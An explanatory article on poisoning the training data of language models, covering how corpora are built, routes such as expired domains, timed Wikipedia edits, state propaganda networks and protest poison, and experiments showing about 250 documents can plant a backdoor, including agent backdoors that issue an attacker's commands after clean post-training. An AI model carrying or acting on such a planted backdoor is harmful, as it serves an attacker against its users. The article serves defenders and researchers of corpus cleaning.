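# Poisoned training data and how to clean a large text corpus for meaning as well as form

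## What a training corpus is and what it means to poison one

A training corpus is the collection of documents from which a language model learns. For today's large models, it runs to trillions of words. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in that collection to change what the trained model does. The practice is older than language models. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Language models made the problem more serious because their corpora are too large for people to read and come mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish.

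### What the corpus contains

Most companies keep their corpora secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into the institute's Olmo 3 models. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word) from 3.87 billion documents. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, web pages about mathematics 2.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Reading one document a minute without stopping, a person would need more than 7,000 years to finish.

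The web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 with a staff of about 18. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, produces a new archive roughly once a month that anyone can download for free. Common Crawl says its archives total more than 10 petabytes and cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of them. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and about a third of the addresses had not been visited by any earlier crawl. Because the web changes so quickly, a developer cannot inspect it once and rely on the result.

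Common Crawl leaves most of the filtering to the people who use its data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion, fewer than 4%. They removed duplicates and pages that were from blocklisted sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repeated phrases, or not in English. Apart from the blocklist, these steps are all surface cleaning, which filters pages by their form and doesn't check whether they are true.

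Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the remaining text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. The model reads the numbers in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really does come next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum

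−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Truth appears nowhere in this formula. A false sentence moves the parameters in the same way as a true one, and that is the opening a poisoner uses.

### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, mostly on web text. It produces a model that can continue any text but is awkward to use. The later stages, called post-training, turn that model into an assistant or an agent, which is a model that carries out actions on a computer. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reward it for completing tasks.

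Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as mathematics. Midtraining data can include web text too. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has only 100 billion tokens, and 22.5% of them come from a selected part of Common Crawl. A selected web page makes up about sixty times as large a share of this mix as it would of the pretraining mix.

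Outsiders have a much harder time reaching the post-training data, which companies usually curate in private. But outside contractors often write some of it, and an attacker could be among them. Clean post-training also doesn't reliably undo poisoning from pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried four attacks in which 0.1% of the pretraining data was poison, and three of them still had a measurable effect after post-training. The surest repair is to remove the poisoned documents and train again, which repeats the longest part of the work. Olmo 3's larger model took about 56 days to train, and post-training took only nine of them.

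### Three aims of poisoning

NIST defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe attackers' aims ranging from making a model worse at everything to planting a single hidden behaviour that leaves its normal accuracy intact. For language models, it is useful to separate three aims.

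The crudest form of poisoning is general degradation, in which the attacker fills the training data with wrong or useless examples so that the model performs badly for everyone. Developers have a fair chance of noticing, because ordinary tests measure the abilities that suffer.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a false or slanted claim for every user. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and always planted the wrong answer in the factual pairs. They counted the attack as a success when the model gave the planted response a higher probability than its rival. After post-training, one of their models told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave areas in square miles to support the claim. Texas is actually larger by more than half. Ordinary questions bring out such answers, so a tester could find them by asking, but nobody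 has a list of all the questions to ask.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues built models that produced gibberish when the trigger was present, in some cases for every such prompt, but were otherwise as fluent as clean models. A backdoor can also trigger harmful actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then trained the model to act as an agent using only clean data. With the more effective of their two triggers, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. On a standard set of ordinary requests, it did so in 0.0% of samples. Poisoned models of that size also scored about the same on general benchmarks as the unpoisoned model, averaging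 58.5% against 58.3%. An evaluation that does not include the trigger is therefore unlikely to find a backdoor.

The amount of poison in a corpus can be measured as a poison rate, the share of the corpus that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents. The two can give very different impressions of the same attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. A poison rate of 0.1% makes an attack sound much more laborious, because it means a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the corpus.

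### Poisoned training data and planted search results

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web or a private collection of files while they answer, and the system adds what it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a page for the search to find without influencing training, so the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on retrieval databases as training-free. NIST likewise separates attacks at training time from attacks at inference time, when the finished model is in use. If the planted page carries hidden instructions, the attack is usually called indirect prompt injection.

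News reports about "poisoned" chatbots often confuse false search results with poisoned training data, although the two need different repairs. If a chatbot's search returns a false page, the operator can block the page so that later searches don't return it. Blocking doesn't help once a model has learned from the page, because the effect is in the model's parameters. It appears even with search switched off and can last until someone trains the model again. Taking the page off the web may not help either, because Common Crawl's raw records can't be changed once written, and another developer may train on the old copy years later.

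The two can also work together. Some backdoor triggers are so rare in normal text that the attacker has to put them where the model will read them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a web page that an agent visits. Training on the poisoned corpus creates the behaviour and the live page triggers it, so cleaning the corpus addresses only the first step.

### Form, meaning and consistency

Suppose there were a drug called zeltarin whose official leaflet set the maximum adult dose at 40 mg a day. Bad text about zeltarin could enter a corpus in four versions, each needing a different check.

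| Version | What the corpus contains | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Garbled | "zeltarin zeltarin mg 40 dose buy dose day max max" | Form |
| 2. Fluent and false | "Adults may take up to 400 mg of zeltarin a day." | Truth |
| 3. Plausible alone, contradicted elsewhere | One page: "Patients with kidney disease start on 10 mg." Another page: "Patients with kidney disease must not take zeltarin." | Consistency |
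| 4. Harmless one by one | Thousands of stories and diary entries in which somebody takes a second tablet and feels better | Patterns across the whole corpus, or a test of the trained model |

A program can reject the garbled version by counting repeated words, without understanding the text. The same program would miss the second version, which differs from a correct sentence by a single zero. Catching it takes a semantic check, a test of what the text claims. A pharmacist with the leaflet in hand could do this, and so could an LLM judge, a language model that reads documents and decides whether to keep them. Neither could tell whether the extra zero was an attack or a typing error, but this hardly matters for cleaning, because a model trained on the text would learn the same wrong dose either way.

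Backdoor poison can be just as well formed. Hu and colleagues compared imitation chat transcripts, whose format a filter could search for, with documents in ordinary prose. The prose worked considerably better in most of the configurations they tried.

A careful reader of either page about kidney patients would find nothing to object to, because real drugs have rules of both kinds and this leaflet does not mention kidneys. The problem shows only in a consistency check, which compares the two pages to see whether both can be true. The check does not show which page is wrong, and going with the majority is risky because an attacker may have written nine of the ten pages on the subject.

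The fourth version contains no claim about dosage. Every story in it might be true, and no sensible editor would delete a page because a character took another tablet. But a model that learns to predict how such stories continue may come to treat doubling the dose as normal when a headache lingers. To anticipate this, a defender would have to count across the corpus whether the second tablet appears far more often with zeltarin than with similar drugs, and check whether the stories come from a handful of sites or a single month. Checking takes much more work after the first row of the table, because form is visible in the document itself, while everything else requires outside knowledge.

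### How to score a filter

Three figures describe how well any of these checks performs. For example, a filter might screen a batch of 10 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents, and flag 8 of the poisoned ones and 20 of the clean ones.

Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the filter catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 8 out of 28, or about 29%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the filter flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

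Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. If the same 10 poisoned documents are mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the same filter still catches 8 and flags 2% of the clean documents, but 2% is now 2,000 documents, so precision falls to 0.4%. A published precision figure therefore means little unless the test data contained about the same proportion of poison as a real corpus would.

### The order of work

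A defender should first identify how outsiders can get text into the corpus, since this determines which documents deserve suspicion, and then set a limit on how many poisoned documents can get through without putting the model at risk. Before any filtering, the defender should secure the sources using provenance, the record of where a document came from, when the developer collected it and whether it has changed since. Surface cleaning comes next because it takes little compute and leaves fewer documents for the checks of meaning, which take more. A search for statistical anomalies then covers poison of the fourth kind, which can't be found by reading documents one at a time. Finally, the defender should test the filters, by planting poison on purpose, and the trained model itself.

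## How misleading and malicious text gets into the corpus

Outsiders can get text into a corpus because of assumptions developers make when they collect it. Developers may assume, for instance, that a web address still leads to the same content as last year, or that a website sends their crawler the same page it shows to people. Researchers have worked out how an attacker could buy expired web domains or time edits to Wikipedia, but they have not reported a real case of either. State-linked publishers and anti-AI protesters are already putting text where crawlers can collect it, though it is not yet known whether this changes any model.

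### Web addresses that change hands

Some datasets are mainly lists of web addresses, and every developer who uses one has to download the files. Publishers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. An image-text dataset, for example, lists each caption with the address of its picture. The developer trusts that every address still leads to the picture the dataset's makers saw.

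When a dataset points to files on a domain whose registration has expired, an attacker can register the domain and serve different files from the same addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when a developer will download the data, since the domain will serve the replacement files for as long as the attacker keeps it.

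In 2022, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image-text datasets, by buying expired domains for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that domains holding 0.1% of its images could already be bought for $1,000, because some had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset.

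An old list is dangerous only if people still use it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message so that they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

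Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched for domains that had changed owner as well as pictures, because about three quarters of the domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one picture that had changed since the dataset's release. They found no domains in LAION-400M that had changed both. They found one in a smaller dataset, and that domain's new owner answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. The search covered two of the ten datasets and ended in 2022, so it is weak evidence about later years.

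The $60 figure is out of date and applies to images, not text. Six of the ten datasets have since published hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. Common Crawl saves the text of each page, so everyone who downloads a given archive gets the same words. But a developer who fetches live pages from someone else's list may get pages that have changed since the list was made, and a domain's new owner can still publish text in time for the next crawl. If a filter judges pages by their domain's reputation, the old owner's good reputation helps the new owner's text pass.

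### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, and developers count on that. However, developers normally train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia's operator releases on a fixed schedule. A false edit that is online when the copy is made stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing an edit so that the snapshot includes it.

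At the time of the study, the operator copied the English Wikipedia twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They then examined 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones lasted. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers made no edits themselves and identified reversals from editors' comments.

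Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles "absent any other defensive measures". The estimate is far below 32% because they assumed the timing least favorable to the attacker. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the article could have entered the snapshot, and they gave editors until the latest possible time to reverse it.

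In other respects, the 6.5% estimate is generous to the attacker. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers' IP addresses, and the researchers expect these measures to keep a real attacker below that figure. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker might do better on a few chosen pages.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the languages, Wikipedia was easier to poison than in English. Smaller editions change less between snapshots and take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will reach the highest rates, for the same reasons as in English. But datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so a successful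 edit there would make up a larger share of the training data.

Wikipedia's share of English training data has shrunk. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential Google model from 2018, but only a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The smaller share protects against an attacker who wants to change the corpus as a whole. It offers less protection against one who wants to plant a simple backdoor, which Souly and colleagues did with about 250 documents, a tiny number compared with Wikipedia's millions of articles.

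Carlini and colleagues report no real snapshot attack, but they did not search for one, as they had for attacks through bought domains. A snapshot attack would be hard to recognise, because ordinary vandalism sometimes gets into a snapshot by accident. Delaying each release to allow time for editors' corrections would make such an attack less likely to succeed.

### State-linked content networks

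The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers. The project calls this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

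One publisher with 150 sites can post the same statement on all of them, without breaking into anyone else's site or timing its posts to the crawl. Developers who train on a broad crawl tend to assume that a statement found on many sites has many independent sources.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces how much of this material reaches Common Crawl. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site has a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

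Forty thousand pages are only about one for every 55,000 pages in a single monthly archive, but the network's share could be much larger on a narrow subject that few other sites cover. DFRLab predicts that the pages will "almost certainly" skew models' answers on matters important to Russian foreign policy, above all in languages with less training text. The audit did not measure this effect.

The auditors tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training. They entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model completed a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

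The result can't be carried over to the Pravda network, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its material later. DFRLab writes that training data has "already been compromised", which is fair for the RT article but unproven for the 40,000 Pravda pages. Completing the article from its opening also shows only that the model memorised the text. It doesn't show how the model would answer if asked whether the laboratories existed.

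During 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but the test can't establish that, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

Common Crawl didn't capture the articles of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Glassbridge's pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same domains were ordinary text, and Llama reproduced almost word for word one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War. Press releases usually appear on many websites, so Llama may have learned this one elsewhere.

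There is better evidence that state media can influence a model once it is in the training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

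They then gave a smaller Llama model additional pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in an ordinary corpus, where those documents would be mixed with billions of others. Most state media isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, since governments were scripting news for human readers long before anyone trained a chatbot on it, but this result gives them a reason to start writing for models too.

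### Grooming or gaps in coverage

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, did much to spread the idea of grooming. It tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the number and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

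In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of these used the link to support the claim. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published a more casual retest with a similar outcome. When given two of the claims from NewsGuard's test, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed them as false and linked to fact-checkers.

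Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Links to Pravda sites appeared almost only in response to prompts about details the mainstream press had not covered, such as a particular story about laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. In their view, alarm about foreign manipulation mostly flatters the manipulators, and the remedy is more good reporting on neglected subjects.

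The figures are a useful correction to NewsGuard's, but the argument from data voids is less convincing. A publisher who floods the web would have the most influence where nobody else has written anything, so a concentration of links on obscure subjects fits both explanations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose, and they call their study preliminary. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, attributes some failures to gaps in coverage and others to deliberate manipulation.

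Neither test provides much evidence about training data, because the chatbots could search the web while they answered. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the search found the page. To measure grooming through training data, researchers would have to switch search off and question models trained on data recent enough to include the network's output.

Gaps in coverage also matter for training, and they are widening. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media, defined broadly to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages in this count in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

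Much of the recent increase in controlled outlets' share came from many independent outlets blocking crawlers since 2024. Independent outlets' pages in the dataset fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. A corpus can therefore cover a subject poorly even when the web covers it well. The consequences may be small in English, where state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025. In Uyghur it makes up 17.8%, and more than half of that comes from controlled outlets. A model can learn a government's version of events in such a language even if nobody plants text in the corpus.

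### Protest poisoning

Some opponents of AI poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, which attracted press attention in January 2026, is a web service that endlessly generates faulty text and code. Website owners can redirect suspected AI crawlers to it, so that the crawlers collect its output instead of the site's own pages. The people behind the project say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies, though that claim rests on this one source.

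The best measurements come from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three trained readers examined 322 of these by hand and found at least one defect in 68%, such as reversed program logic or a baseball team that does not exist. The other 32% appeared harmless to them.

Very little of Poison Fountain's text has reached Common Crawl's public archive. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address, ten of them code. It had no record of the only independent installation that the researchers could identify. Volunteers' websites are supposed to spread the poison, so this is a poor result, but these figures may understate its reach. The service generates a new text for every request, so there is no fixed wording to search for on sites that nobody has announced.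 AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect.

Filters might not catch the faulty code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran code from the service through a copy of the cleaning process for StarCoder2, an open programming model. Of that code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But StarCoder2's developers took their data from repositories like those on GitHub, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one, and a tool that does this already exists.

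In the same study, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that protest material can reach a finished dataset. They searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page generated by Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit. Tarpits trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The page's text is fluent nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas. FineWeb's releases up to June 2025 are too old to contain anything from Poison Fountain.

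No one has shown that Poison Fountain has affected a trained model, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train one on its output. Large models cope well with random errors, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but are vulnerable to small numbers of errors that all push in the same direction. Poison Fountain's mistakes are scattered across topics from sport to image files, so a few dozen of them would probably have little effect among the web's ordinary mistakes.

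A second protest takes place in a Reddit group that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison and Reddit's spokesperson calls r/poisonai. The group dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Members post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. One false story, cited in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, reports a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it regards the posts as satire.

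The group had its greatest success in June 2026, when the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users the false answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) records the case as data poisoning. But the details suggest that the answer came from live search. The story was only weeks old, DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the answer since, and a news report from the same month, listed in the AI Incident Database, says the answer cited two websites. The episode shows how easily a hoax can get into a search tool's answers, but there is no known effect of the group's posts on a trained model.

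The posts could still end up in a later corpus, where a joke may lose the context that shows it is a joke. People can also plant text on other people's websites through public comment sections and adverts, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models how much of this text survives cleaning.

### How the routes compare

The routes that give an attacker the most control have no known real cases. Propagandists and protesters depend on a crawler visiting their pages and being able to read them, and on the filters keeping the text, but they can publish continuously and need only some of it to get through.

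| Route | Cost to the attacker | Reach | Certain or a matter of chance | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | $60 for 0.01% of two image-text datasets in 2022 | Everyone who fetches the listed files after the purchase | Close to certain, unless the developer checks hashes or filters out the file | None in the two datasets searched |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Little money, but many edits | Everyone who trains on that snapshot | Chance for each edit; estimated at 6.5% in English without other defences | No reported case |
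| State-linked networks | No published figure; Pravda runs about 150 sites | Any corpus made from public crawls, especially on neglected subjects and in small languages | Chance; depends on crawlers, page design and filters | About 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl, with no demonstrated effect on a trained model; one RT article memorised by Llama 3.1 |
| Poison Fountain | Little for a participating website | Any crawler that a participating site forwards | Chance | 14 documents in Common Crawl; no demonstrated effect on a trained model |
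| Hoaxes on Reddit | Free | Live search within days; training only if a developer collects the posts | Chance | One widely reported false search answer; no demonstrated effect on a trained model |

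## How much poison it takes and what filters must therefore achieve

A filter must remove enough poisoned documents that the attack fails, even if it misses some, so the defender needs to know how many can remain. In experiments on the simplest kind of backdoor, the limit was roughly 100 documents, whatever the size of the corpus. The limits are much less certain for poisoning that slants a model's beliefs and for backdoors that make an agent act.

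### From a percentage to a count

Early experiments on pretraining measured poison as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their main experiments used a poison rate of 0.1%. They then tried lower rates for the easiest attack, which makes a model write gibberish when a trigger appears. This attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but at a tenth of that rate it was no longer clear that it did. Only one attack failed at 0.1%, and it was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Its trigger changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text, but did not make the models measurably less safe than clean ones.

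Models of all five sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned tokens or on their number. If the share matters, an attacker who needs 0.001% would have to get 59 million tokens into Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but if the number matters, the one million tokens that made up 0.001% in the experiment would still be enough.

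Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest model therefore read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

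The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens. It is the training sum from the first section, averaged over the tokens and turned back from a logarithm into an ordinary number. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably worse by then.

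With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, even though the poison rate was more than twenty times lower.

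The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts that show more precisely where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. In the two largest models, the gibberish began after the model had read about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and nearly reached its full effect by 200 to 300. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. The well-known figure of 250 is just one of the three amounts the researchers tried, and the threshold for the larger models is probably only a little above 100. A defender should treat 100 remaining poisoned documents as the point where danger begins, with no safety margin included.

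The number of documents is also a rough measure of poison, since one page can be a hundred times as long as another. The two studies agree fairly well when the poison is counted in tokens. The gibberish attack began to work between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens for Souly and colleagues, and between 100,000 and one million for Zhang and colleagues, who measured it after post-training. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer.

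One enormous page may not work as well as 250 ordinary ones. Models learn from text in batches and adjust their parameters once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suspect that the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate batches. But a developer who cuts long pages into pieces and shuffles them would spread the poison over many batches, so it makes sense to limit both the number of documents and the number of tokens that any one source can contribute.

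### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. They also tried fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, switched to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts once its dataset contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

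The number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth of its original value, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. Pythia learned to switch languages from four batches that contained only poison, whether it was a quarter of the way through training or nearly finished. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The number stays constant as the corpus grows, but it varies with the behaviour and the training recipe.

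*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same result for a hidden action in an agent. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and there was no steady trend with the poison rate. Near the threshold number of poisoned examples, the outcome depended on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the chance events in training. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 took the hidden action on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

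A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from it that the trigger is harmless. Clean text can even make a backdoor stronger, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in fine-tuning. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

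Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which can be reduced to two weights. Let a be the weight that ties German to the task of writing number lists, and b the weight that ties it to the name Michael. The poisoned lists always contain both the task and the name, so they fix only the sum:

a + b = 1.

Training tends to put the weight on the task, which nobody notices in conversation because the task doesn't come up there. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German influence, so the weight on the task, a, becomes 0. All the weight then falls on the name (b = 1), which can come up in any conversation.

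The experiment used an unusual way of passing on a trait, but the researchers got similar results with old-fashioned bird names and with a small image classifier. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In practice, a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone may see no effect and approve documents that would plant a backdoor once mixed into the corpus.

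Continued training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five batches of poison near the end of its training and then finished the run with clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further training, so each equal drop took several times as much clean text as the one before. Strings that only resembled the trigger also became less likely to set off the backdoor. A tester who guesses almost the right trigger is therefore less likely to detect the backdoor in the finished model than in an earlier copy.

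### A backdoor that survives into an agent

Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker who wants to do real damage needs a behaviour that survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not show this for their pretraining backdoors. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the switch to German almost disappeared. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know the behaviour can't write such examples.

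Hu and colleagues tested the harder case by training models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then put each model through all the usual stages of post-training, using only clean data, to make it a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands into a terminal. The stronger of their two triggers is a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and the weaker is a rare string.

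| Model size | Stronger trigger, single attempt | Stronger trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Weaker trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

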